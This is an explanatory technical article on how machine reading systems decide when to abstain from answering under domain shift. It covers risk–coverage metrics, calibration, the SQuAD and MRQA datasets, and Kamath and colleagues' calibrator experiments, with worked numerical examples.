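# Selective Prediction and Abstention under Domain Shift in Machine Reading Systems

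## What does it mean for a reading system to abstain?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system either answers or abstains on each input, according to a confidence score. In machine reading, where a system answers questions about a text, abstaining means withholding an answer because it is likely to be wrong. A search engine abstains in this sense when it shows its usual list of links without a highlighted answer above them. The idea goes back to machines of the 1950s that read printed numerals on business documents.

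Reading systems need to be able to abstain because people ask them questions their developers did not foresee. A system makes more errors on questions unlike those it was trained on, and its confidence score becomes less useful for identifying those errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied both problems in one experiment, as far as they knew for the first time in language processing.

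### From a passage to an answer

Their experiment concerns extractive question answering. The system receives a passage and a question, and must answer with a span, an unbroken stretch of words copied from the passage. The best-known collection of such questions is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, so the right answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity".

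The question comes without a list of options, so every span of the passage is a candidate answer. A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 spans. *Selective Prediction under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (Kamath, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the average length of a SQuAD passage as 137 tokens (roughly, words). A passage of that length has 9,453 candidate answers.

The base model, the part of the system that produces the answer, has to pick one of them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues described a common method in *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model of that name, and Kamath and colleagues used a BERT model for their own experiment. The model computes two scores for each word in the passage, one for the word as the start of the answer and one for the word as its end. A function called the softmax then turns each set of scores into probabilities:

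$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word i, and the sum runs over all the words. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A span's score is its start score plus its end score, and the model's answer is the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Multiplying the start and end probabilities gives a probability for the whole span.

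A base model that answers by selecting a span of the passage assigns probabilities that sum to one over the passage's words, whatever the question. Some span therefore always scores highest, even when the model has found nothing useful in the text, and the model returns that span as its answer. The model can abstain only if a mechanism for doing so is added.

The usual score is exact match, which *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) defines as the percentage of predictions that exactly match at least one of the reference answers. The comparison ignores punctuation and articles. Because people draw the boundaries of an answer differently, Rajpurkar's team collected at least two extra answers for every question in the development and test sets. Even so, "under gravity" counts as wrong unless an annotator highlighted both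 words. On the SQuAD test set, people score only 82.3%, compared with 87.4% for the best version of BERT in the 2018 paper. Some of the "errors" in this field are therefore just differences in wording, and exact match sometimes penalises a system for showing a good answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A question is in-domain if it comes from the same distribution as the base model's training data, and out-of-domain (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Domain shift occurs when a trained system receives OOD questions.

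For a model trained on SQuAD, a familiar question is "What can result from disorders of the immune system?", a plain question from SQuAD written by someone who could see the Wikipedia paragraph. An unfamiliar one comes from SearchQA, which is built from clues in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and describes the "other" worldly 1948 novel that made Truman Capote famous. This clue is a statement with a pun in it, and its passage is a string of snippets from a web search. SearchQA passages average 749 tokens, more than five times the length of SQuAD's. "Domain" in this literature therefore covers much more than subject matter. Kamath and colleagues treat each dataset as its own domain, and the datasets differ in where the text comes from, how people phrased the questions, and whether the question or the passage came first.

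A reading system may also abstain when the input is familiar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes novelty rejection, where the input is too dissimilar to the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where the model has not captured the right relation between input and answer. A passage containing two dates that both fit the question could call for ambiguity rejection even if its style is ordinary. According to the survey, a filter that looks only at the input typically serves only novelty rejection. Without the model's output, such a filter cannot detect signs that the model is handling an ordinary question poorly.

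### Coverage and risk

A selective predictor consists of an answer, a confidence score $c$ and a threshold $\gamma$. The system shows the answer if $c \geq \gamma$ and abstains otherwise. The simplest score is MaxProb, the probability that the base model assigns to its top answer, but the definitions below hold for any score.

Two quantities describe what a given threshold does to a test set. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, write them as simple counts, which amount to this:

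$$\text{coverage}(\gamma) = \frac{\text{number of questions with } c \geq \gamma}{\text{number of all questions}}$$

$$\text{risk}(\gamma) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } c \geq \gamma}{\text{number of questions with } c \geq \gamma}$$

Risk is calculated only over the questions a system answers, so a system can reduce it to almost zero by answering very few. A risk figure is close to meaningless on its own, which is why researchers report it with coverage.

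Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets four wrong. The table lists all ten answers from most to least confident, with invented scores. Each row gives the coverage and risk when the threshold equals that row's score.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% |
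| 5 | 0.84 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.71 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.62 | right | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 40.0% |

With the threshold at 0.93, the system answers three of the ten questions and gets them all right, so the risk at 30% coverage is zero. At 50% coverage, one answer in five is wrong, a risk of 20%. If the system never abstains, the risk is 40%, which is the base model's error rate.

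Developers often start instead with a required accuracy and ask how many questions the system can answer while maintaining it. Coverage at 80% accuracy is the largest coverage at which risk is at or below 20%. In this example it is 60%, with six answers and one error. A seventh answer adds a second error, and no larger coverage brings the risk back down to 20%. The definition specifies the largest coverage because risk does not rise steadily as coverage grows. The system misses the 80% target at 40% coverage, where the error at rank 4 is one of only four answers, but meets it again at 50% and 60%.

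Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. For the ten questions, averaging the risk column gives an area of about 0.189, or 18.9 on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use. If the scores were random, the expected risk would be 40% at every coverage and the area would be about 40.

Even a perfect ordering does not bring the area to zero. Put the four wrong answers at the bottom of the table and risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage, but after that the system has only wrong answers left to give. Kamath's thesis works out the general case for a base model with overall error rate $R$. Up to a coverage of $1-R$ the risk is zero, and at any larger coverage $x$ the errors make up $x-(1-R)$ of the $x$ questions answered. The smallest possible area is therefore

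$$\int_{1-R}^{1} \frac{x-(1-R)}{x}\,dx = R + (1-R)\ln(1-R)$$

which for $R = 0.4$ comes to about 9.4. (With only ten questions the curve moves in coarse steps, and the best attainable average is 11.3.) It follows that two areas are comparable as measures of a confidence score only if the base model is the same, since a more accurate base model lowers the area without any improvement in the score. The area also gives equal weight to every coverage level, including ones at which nobody would run the system. Kamath and colleagues report it alongside coverage at fixed accuracies, and for a practical decision the second kind of figure is probably the more useful.

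### Ranking and calibration

These calculations used the confidence scores only to rank the answers. If we halved every score in the table, a threshold of 0.40 would accept the same answers that 0.80 did before, and coverage, risk and area would stay the same.

Calibration is a different property. It measures how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, it should rain on about three of them. The scores in the table average 0.77 while the system is right 60% of the time, so they are too high overall. Halving them lowers the average to 0.38, which is too low, but doesn't change the selective prediction.

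Confidence scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Kamath's thesis describes a hypothetical test set on which every wrong answer has a lower score than every right one, with the scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1. No selective predictor could do better with that base model, yet the scores are too high for nearly all the wrong answers and too low for nearly all the right ones. Conversely, a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated over the test set as a whole, but its scores give no way to choose among the answers, so it must show all of them or none.

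Calibration matters again when the scores are wrong by different amounts for different kinds of question. Suppose questions 9 and 10 in the table are unfamiliar, and the base model gives its wrong answers to them scores of 0.97 and 0.96. Those answers now rank second and third, and coverage at 80% accuracy falls from 60% to 10%, even though the base model gives the same ten answers and the other eight scores are unchanged. If all ten scores had been inflated in proportion, coverage would have stayed at 60%.

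### Where the idea came from

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, set out the mathematics of abstention in 1957 for machines that read numerals in magnetic ink (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, IEEE Press, 1977). Worn print and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, so Chow proposed a machine with one channel for each possible character and an extra "rejection channel". It computes how probable each character is, given the signal from the read head, and rejects the signal if the probability of the most likely character is below a set fraction of the total. Chow proved that no other rule has a lower error rate for the same rejection rate (a more general version weights different mistakes differently). Like MaxProb today, the rule sets a threshold on the probability of the top answer. But the proof assumes that the machine has the true probabilities,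 and Chow conceded that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get.

Some early language systems abstained when a step in their processing failed, so they needed no confidence score. Kamath and colleagues recount that Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) recognised statements that it could not parse or that were ambiguous, and that Wendy Lehnert's QUALM (1977) abstained when it could not build a chain of reasoning to support an answer.

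The vocabulary of risk and coverage took its modern form in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). El-Yaniv and Wiener described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that determines whether to output it, and studied which trade-offs between risk and coverage are possible. They showed that a system can avoid errors entirely if the true rule is among the rules the learner considers and the labels contain no noise. The learner keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. Since the true rule is among them, every answer is right. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of inputs the system has to refuse shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, this guarantee can fail. Even for simple linear classifiers,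 there are distributions on which a system with zero risk must refuse every input.

Deep neural networks rarely satisfy such assumptions. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a more practical approach, leaving a trained image classifier unchanged and accepting a prediction only when its top softmax probability passed a threshold. Other researchers had objected that softmax outputs are not real probabilities, but Geifman and El-Yaniv replied that the scores only need to rank the predictions. They compared this method with one that requires more computation, running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the softmax method had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, against more than 20% for the other method. When a prediction counted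 as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, they could guarantee an error of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while still classifying almost 60% of the images. This guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled sample used to set the threshold.

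## Why do reading systems fail on unfamiliar questions without noticing?

Kamath and colleagues trained their base model, a small version of BERT, to answer questions on SQuAD alone. It picked an accepted answer for 81% of new SQuAD questions, but for only 40% to 48% of questions on four other datasets and 18% of the *Jeopardy!* clues in SearchQA. On an even mixture of SQuAD and one of the other five datasets, about 40% of its answers were wrong on average.

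The table lists these accuracies with the main differences between the datasets, which Kamath's thesis describes. The third column gives the accuracy after the team added 2,000 questions from the same dataset to the model's training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, trained on SQuAD only | With 2,000 questions added | Passage | Average passage length (tokens) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.0% | – | Wikipedia paragraph | 137 | Crowdworkers who saw the passage |
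| TriviaQA | 48.4% | 50.5% | Web text found through Bing | 784 | Trivia and quiz-league websites |
| HotpotQA | 44.9% | 53.6% | Two linked Wikipedia paragraphs | 232 | Crowdworkers asked to combine both paragraphs |
| Natural Questions | 42.8% | 54.9% | Wikipedia paragraph, list or table | 153 | Real Google searches |
| NewsQA | 40.5% | 44.0% | CNN article | 599 | Crowdworkers who saw only the headline and a summary |
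| SearchQA | 18.0% | 59.8% | Snippets found through Google | 749 | *Jeopardy!* clues |

No single column explains the drop in accuracy. Natural Questions uses Wikipedia passages about as long as SQuAD's, yet accuracy on it is roughly half as high. TriviaQA has the longest passages and the best score of the five.

The oddest result is on SearchQA, where two thousand examples more than tripled the accuracy, so the model could already find answers in that kind of text and mostly lacked familiarity with the format. On NewsQA, the same number of examples added less than four points.

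Part of the drop also comes from how answers are marked. SQuAD's test questions have several accepted answers, but many questions in the other datasets have only one. When Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident "errors" on TriviaQA, 62 were valid alternative answers or spans with slightly different boundaries. On HotpotQA the figure was 34. These samples came from the most confident errors, so the share among all errors is probably lower, but the true accuracies must be somewhat higher than those in the table.

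### Evidence from other tests

The datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the text. They repeated SQuAD's procedure, giving crowdworkers the same instructions and passages of similar length, but took the passages from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Then they ran over 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions.

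Answers were scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "gravity", then "under gravity" gets an F1 of about 67 out of 100, where exact match would give zero. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Members of the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set and lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people. The models did nearly as well on new Wikipedia articles as on the old test set, so they had not simply memorised it.

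The cause is still unclear. About 20% of Reddit and Amazon questions required general knowledge to match the question's wording to the text, compared with 8% of SQuAD questions. But reweighting the SQuAD results to match the mix of reasoning types in the Reddit and Amazon questions predicted virtually none of the drop in performance. Differences in answer types and sentence structure explained only a small part of it.

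Training on more varied data only partly solves the problem. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six datasets and were tested on twelve others. The best system, from Baidu, averaged 84.1 F1 on the six familiar datasets and 72.5 on the twelve unfamiliar ones. It scored higher on both than a larger BERT model (76.3 and 61.8), but still lost nearly 12 points on the unfamiliar datasets. These gaps also reflect how hard each dataset is. Among the unfamiliar datasets, the Baidu system did better on the six that the organisers had kept entirely secret (76.1) than on the six for which they had released development data (68.9).

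Current models have been tested less thoroughly. The closest work to the SQuAD experiments is *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which found that when passages change in ways that occur naturally, the errors of BERT-style models carry over to a significant extent to large language models. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) studied information extraction, a related task in which a model pulls specified facts out of a text. Leaving one domain out of the training data of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reduced performance only slightly when that domain was one of two kinds of news, but by 4.8 to 6.7 F1 points when it was peer reviews.

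Training can even make a model worse on datasets it has not seen. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to write questions that extract facts from a document, then tested them on unseen datasets. On DocEE, which has long and complex documents, F1 rose by 7 to 9 points. On GENEVA, it fell from 59.1 to 52.8 for the smaller model and from 58.3 to 52.9 for the larger. GENEVA's annotators often mark several mentions of the same thing, so the untrained models' broad questions suited it better than the narrower ones learned in training. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results don't show how much the strongest systems would lose.

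### Where the errors come from

Some unfamiliar passages require a system to connect distant parts of the text, which SQuAD's short paragraphs rarely do. In one TriviaQA passage, the system has to link "the tire company" to "Michelin", which appears many words earlier. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA questions on which their system abstained although the base model had the right answer. Of these, 45 involved long-range references, including references to an article's title. Another 16 or so contained phrases that would be unusual in SQuAD, such as "said bye bye" for "banned". These cases show only why the system abstained on correct answers, but the same features seem likely to cause wrong answers too.

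Long passages also create a technical problem, because BERT can take in only 512 tokens at a time. For their baseline system, Fisch and colleagues cut longer passages into overlapping windows and trained only on those that contained the answer. At test time the system also had to process windows without the answer, and a span from one of these could get the highest score. A team from Apple found that adding windows without answers to the training data improved F1 by up to 4 points on the familiar datasets and up to 1.5 on unfamiliar ones.

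Some unfamiliar questions also require reasoning that the training questions never did. Many HotpotQA questions are "multi-hop," meaning that the first paragraph identifies something and the second gives the requested fact about it. According to Kamath's thesis, the SQuAD model correctly answered 60% of HotpotQA's training questions, which include easier ones, and 45% of the evaluation questions, which are all labeled "hard" in the dataset.

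A correct answer is weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to it. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for a length, and its passage mentions only one. A model can answer correctly by looking for any length, but this shortcut stops working when a passage mentions two. Of 100 HotpotQA questions that the system refused but the base model answered correctly, 65 had passages in which the correct answer was the only plausible candidate.

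Word matching is probably another shortcut. SQuAD's question writers could see the paragraph as they wrote, so a long question tends to share many words with the sentence that answers it. In SearchQA, the clue often appears in the passage word for word because the snippets come from a web search. A model that has learned to pick answers near matching words would pick one near the copied clue, whether or not the correct answer is there. This might account for some of the 18%, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of word matching.

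### Confidence that falls too little

Domain shift is a problem for selective prediction because confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy. Kamath and colleagues found that MaxProb was lower on average for OOD questions, but the drop was too small. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on OOD questions.

The softmax explains part of the problem. Suppose something about a passage lowers the score of every word in it by the same amount $k$. The probabilities do not change at all:

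$$\frac{e^{s_i-k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j-k}} = \frac{e^{-k}\,e^{s_i}}{e^{-k}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The softmax turns scores of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and does the same with scores of −6, −8 and −9. Low scores throughout a strange passage might be a useful warning, but the softmax removes it. The probabilities reflect only how much higher the best span scores than the others in the same passage. In the HotpotQA example, the only length in the passage has no close competitor, so it can get a high probability whether or not it answers the question.

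MaxProb falls when the candidates' scores are closer together or when there are more candidates. If a start word scores 7 points above every other word, its probability is 0.89 in a passage of 137 words but 0.73 in a passage of 400 words, because the many small probabilities of the other words add up. Longer passages therefore tend to lower MaxProb even when the lead is the same. A drop in MaxProb is at best a rough sign that the text is unfamiliar.

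MaxProb was also too low on SQuAD itself, where answers with a score of 0.6 were correct 80% of the time. In training, each SQuAD question has one correct span, so the model learns to estimate the chance that a single annotator highlighted that span. At test time, an answer counts as correct if it matches any of at least three annotators' spans. If an answer has a 60% chance of matching each of three annotators, and they choose independently, the chance that it matches at least one is $1 - 0.4^3$, or 94%. Annotators' choices are not independent, because none will match the answer if the model has misread the question, so the true figure should fall between 60% and 94%. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but was still overconfident on the other datasets.

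### One threshold for two kinds of question

Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions is a problem when they are mixed with familiar ones, because the same confidence threshold has to serve for both. If every question were unfamiliar, a developer could compensate by setting a higher threshold.

This example uses 200 questions in four groups of 50, again with invented numbers. The last two columns show the results when the threshold is set at that row's score.

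| Group | Confidence | Right answers | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 0.9 | 48 of 50 | 25% | 96.0% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 0.8 | 30 of 50 | 50% | 78.0% |
| Familiar, hard | 0.6 | 40 of 50 | 75% | 78.7% |
| Unfamiliar, hard | 0.5 | 15 of 50 | 100% | 66.5% |

Within each domain, the ranking is sensible because easy questions score higher than hard ones. But in the mixture, the easy unfamiliar questions (60% right) rank above the hard familiar ones (80% right), so coverage at 80% accuracy is only 25%. If these two groups swapped places, the system could answer both familiar groups at 88% accuracy, and coverage would double to 50%.

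The real data show the same pattern. Kamath and colleagues set MaxProb's threshold for 80% accuracy on the even mixture. The system's answers were then 92% right on SQuAD and 58% right on the other datasets. Combined with the overall coverage of 48%, these averages imply that the system refused about two fifths of the SQuAD questions, and that the base model had the right answer to nearly two thirds of those. So the base model was right more often on the SQuAD questions the system refused than on the unfamiliar questions it answered.

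When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from one other dataset, MaxProb did about as well as a second model trained to predict errors. It fell clearly behind only when the test mixed the two sources. A deployed system isn't told where a question comes from, so it can't simply use a separate threshold for each source.

### Why rescaling the scores does not help

Correcting the confidence scores so that answers scored 0.6 are right 60% of the time doesn't change any decisions if the scores stay in the same order and the threshold moves with them, just as halving all the scores didn't. In the table of 200 questions, no such correction can move the hard familiar questions above the easy unfamiliar ones.

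Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. They define the selective classification gap as the difference, at any given coverage, between the accuracy of a perfect ranking and the accuracy the system achieves.

The SQuAD model answers about 60% of the even mixture correctly. A perfect ranking would place all of these correct answers above the wrong ones, so the system could answer 75% of the questions at 80% accuracy. MaxProb reaches 80% accuracy at 48% coverage, where a perfect ranking would be 100% accurate.

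Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap at coverage $c$ by a sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap}(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

The noise term covers questions whose answers are inherently uncertain, and no system can remove it. The model term measures how far the base model falls short of the best possible predictor. The sample term reflects the limited number of test questions, and the last one collects practical problems such as imperfect training and domain shift. The ranking term is

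$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \text{E}[\eta \mid \text{best choice}] - \text{E}[\eta \mid \text{actual choice}]$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the model's answer to a question is right, and the two averages run over the questions that a perfect selector and the real one would answer at coverage $c$. For the 200 questions at 50% coverage it is 88% minus 78%, or 10 points.

The terms are not fully separate. A stronger base model often also ranks its answers better, and in the mixture of reading questions, domain shift harms performance largely by making the ranking worse. The breakdown is therefore more useful as a checklist than as an exact account of where errors come from.

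The most common correction for confidence scores is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on a held-out sample. With three or more candidate answers, scaling can occasionally change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top probabilities are 0.58 and 0.51. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 0.41 and 0.43, so the second input now ranks higher.

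They argue that such swaps need closely matched scores and are therefore rare. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made the confidence scores much better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap because it reorders the answers. A smaller test with the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions gave the same result. They did not test span selection, where thousands of candidates per passage may leave more room for swaps. Temperature scaling has a further weakness in the SQuAD case, because a developer who chose $T$ on SQuAD, where MaxProb is too low, would raise the scores on every dataset, including those where they are already too high.

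The gap also grew under shift. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs with increasingly strong blur, noise, fog and other effects, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of the perfect ranking. They also saw a gap on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital. Most of this evidence is about images, so it supports the finding on reading systems only indirectly. In both cases, though, abstention is most needed when inputs are unfamiliar, and it becomes less reliable as they become less familiar.

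To improve the ranking, a system needs information that the original score lacks. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small extra network on an image model's internal features to predict its mistakes, using CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. The network detected errors that the model's own confidence score did not flag, and temperature scaling did not remove that advantage.

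## Can a second model learn to predict the reader's errors?

A second model can predict the reader's errors to a useful extent. Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a calibrator, to predict whether the base model's answer was right, and used its prediction as the confidence score instead of MaxProb. On an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer 56% of them at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% under MaxProb. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 75% at that accuracy.

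The unfamiliar questions in the calibrator's training data came from a different dataset than those in the test, so the experiment also measures how well what the calibrator learns from one kind of unfamiliar question carries over to another.

### Three sources of questions

The experiment assumes a developer who has plenty of data like the base model's training data, a little data from somewhere else, and nothing from the domain that will cause trouble. Kamath and colleagues describe this with three distributions. The source distribution, $p_{\text{source}}$, is SQuAD. The known OOD distribution, $q_{\text{known}}$, supplies a small labelled sample of questions unlike SQuAD, of a kind the developer could foresee. The unknown OOD distribution, $q_{\text{unk}}$, supplies questions that appear only at test time. The test set is a mixture:

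$$p_{\text{test}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{source}} + (1-\alpha)\, q_{\text{unk}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of familiar questions, which is one half in the main experiments. The known OOD distribution does not appear in the formula because no test question comes from it.

TriviaQA, HotpotQA, NewsQA, Natural Questions and SearchQA each served as the known OOD dataset in some pairings and the unknown one in others. The two datasets in a pairing were always different, which gave 20 pairings, and the main results are averages over all of them. In one pairing, for example, the developer has 2,000 labelled NewsQA questions, and the test set has 4,000 questions each from SQuAD and TriviaQA.

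Most research on adapting models to new domains assumes more than this, usually some examples from the target domain, even if unlabelled. The weaker assumption seems closer to real deployment, because a developer can nearly always find some unusual questions but can't collect a sample of the ones nobody foresaw.

### How the calibrator works

The calibrator never changes an answer. It only changes the score that decides whether the system shows the answer.

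To train and tune the calibrator, Kamath and colleagues took 2,000 SQuAD questions that the base model had not trained on and 2,000 questions from the known OOD dataset. They ran the base model on all 4,000 and labelled each answer right or wrong by exact match. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 questions of each kind and tuned its settings on the remaining 400 of each. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data and averaged the results.

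The SQuAD questions used to train the calibrator have to be new to the base model. A model usually does better on questions it was trained on than on new ones, so a calibrator trained on the base model's own training questions would predict too few errors. For a similar reason, the team removed the easier questions from the HotpotQA training sample to match the HotpotQA evaluation questions.

For each answer, the calibrator receives seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the predicted answer, and the five highest probabilities the base model gave to candidate answers. These inputs do not include the question's topic.

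The calibrator is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by a chain of simple tests, such as whether the passage is longer than 300 tokens and whether the top probability is above 0.7. Each path through the tree ends in a group of similar training examples, and the tree's estimate is the share of that group that the reader answered correctly. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their estimates. The system compares this average, a number between 0 and 1, with its threshold, just as it would compare MaxProb.

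The earlier example of 200 questions, in which MaxProb ranked the easy unfamiliar questions above the hard familiar ones, shows how this can help. Suppose the familiar passages have about 140 tokens and the unfamiliar ones about 600. Suppose also that the known OOD passages are long, and that the base model is right on 50% of the easy questions about them and 25% of the hard ones. A forest that learned from this sample and from SQuAD would give these scores:

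| Group | MaxProb | Calibrator's score | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 0.9 | 0.96 | 96% |
| Familiar, hard | 0.6 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 0.8 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Unfamiliar, hard | 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% |

The hard familiar questions now rank second, which doubles coverage at 80% accuracy, from 25% to 50%. The calibrator scores the unfamiliar groups too low because its scores reflect a different dataset, but it ranks the groups correctly. If the unfamiliar passages were as short as SQuAD's, passage length could not separate the groups, and the calibrator would have to rely on the probabilities.

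### The main results

Kamath and colleagues compared the calibrator with MaxProb, both on the original base model and on one whose training data also included the 2,000 known OOD questions. They also trained a version of the calibrator on 4,000 SQuAD questions alone, to keep the amount of data the same.

| Method | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
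| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, base model retrained with known OOD data | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known OOD data | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking, original base model | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |
| Perfect ranking, retrained base model | 8.83 | 76.8% | 68.3% |

On a test set of 8,000 questions, replacing MaxProb with the full calibrator lets the system answer about 630 more questions while keeping accuracy at 80%. Roughly 500 of those extra answers are right and 125 are wrong.

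The ceiling of 74.9% follows from the base model's accuracy of 59.9% on the even mixture. At the ceiling, the system shows all of the right answers, and they make up four fifths of the total:

$$\frac{0.599}{\text{coverage}} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{coverage} = \frac{0.599}{0.8} \approx 74.9\%$$

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator therefore closes 7.8 points of a 26.7-point gap, or about 29%. It closes only 18% of the gap at 90% accuracy and 19% when measured by area, so the 80% figure is the most favorable of the three. Kamath and colleagues caution that the ceiling may be unattainable for any real method. A score that always separated right answers from wrong ones would come close to solving the original task.

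These coverage figures also depend on a threshold chosen with the test answers in hand, which a deployed system would not have.

Retraining the base model on the same 2,000 questions helped less. It raised the model's average accuracy on datasets it had not trained on from 38.9% to 41.4%, which raised the ceiling to 76.8%. But the retrained model's MaxProb ranked answers too poorly to realize that gain. The calibrator's coverage was 4.3 points higher at 80% accuracy and 6.7 points higher at 90%. Its area was 1.1 lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.7 from 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The calibrator also did better with every amount of known OOD data that the team tried.

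Very small training sets may still be a problem. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested a calibrator with nearly the same features on one dataset at a time. With 100 training examples, it did worse than MaxProb on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

### How much the unfamiliar examples contribute

The most surprising result is that the calibrator trained only on SQuAD reached 53.7% coverage. That is 5.4 points above MaxProb, or about 70% of the full calibrator's 7.8-point gain. Adding unfamiliar examples to the calibrator's training data contributed the other 2.4 points. The SQuAD-only calibrator also did better than the base model trained on real OOD questions.

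A follow-up experiment led to a very different division of credit. In *Know When To Abstain*, a Stanford course project that Jia mentored, Xie and Wang trained their own BERT model on SQuAD and used the same five OOD datasets. Their calibrator was a series of decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. Its inputs were the top five probabilities, the length of the answer, the length of the question instead of the passage, and several features from inside the base model.

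When trained on both SQuAD and a known OOD dataset, this calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from MaxProb's 50.2% to 57.7%, much as the original calibrator did. When trained on SQuAD alone, it reached only 51.3%, about a seventh of that gain. Coverage fell to 48.7%, below MaxProb, when it was trained on the known OOD data alone.

In both experiments, a mixture of the two kinds of data worked best. The results differ on how much a calibrator can learn from familiar questions, and a likely reason is that the experiments used different features. The 70% figure is best treated as specific to one design.

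### Which questions the system newly answers

Since MaxProb is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, one might expect the calibrator's main effect to be more refusals of those. Kamath and colleagues report that at 80% accuracy, 62% of the questions answered under MaxProb came from SQuAD, compared with 68% under the calibrator. (Their table heads this column "coverage", but the figures are shares of the answered questions.)

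Multiplying these shares by the overall coverage gives the approximate coverage within each domain:

| Method and target accuracy | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on them | Unfamiliar questions answered | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, 80% | 59% | 92.5% | 37% | 58.0% |
| Calibrator, 80% | 76% | 89.1% | 36% | 59.6% |
| MaxProb, 90% | 29% | 97.4% | 14% | 71.2% |
| Calibrator, 90% | 46% | 94.4% | 13% | 72.3% |

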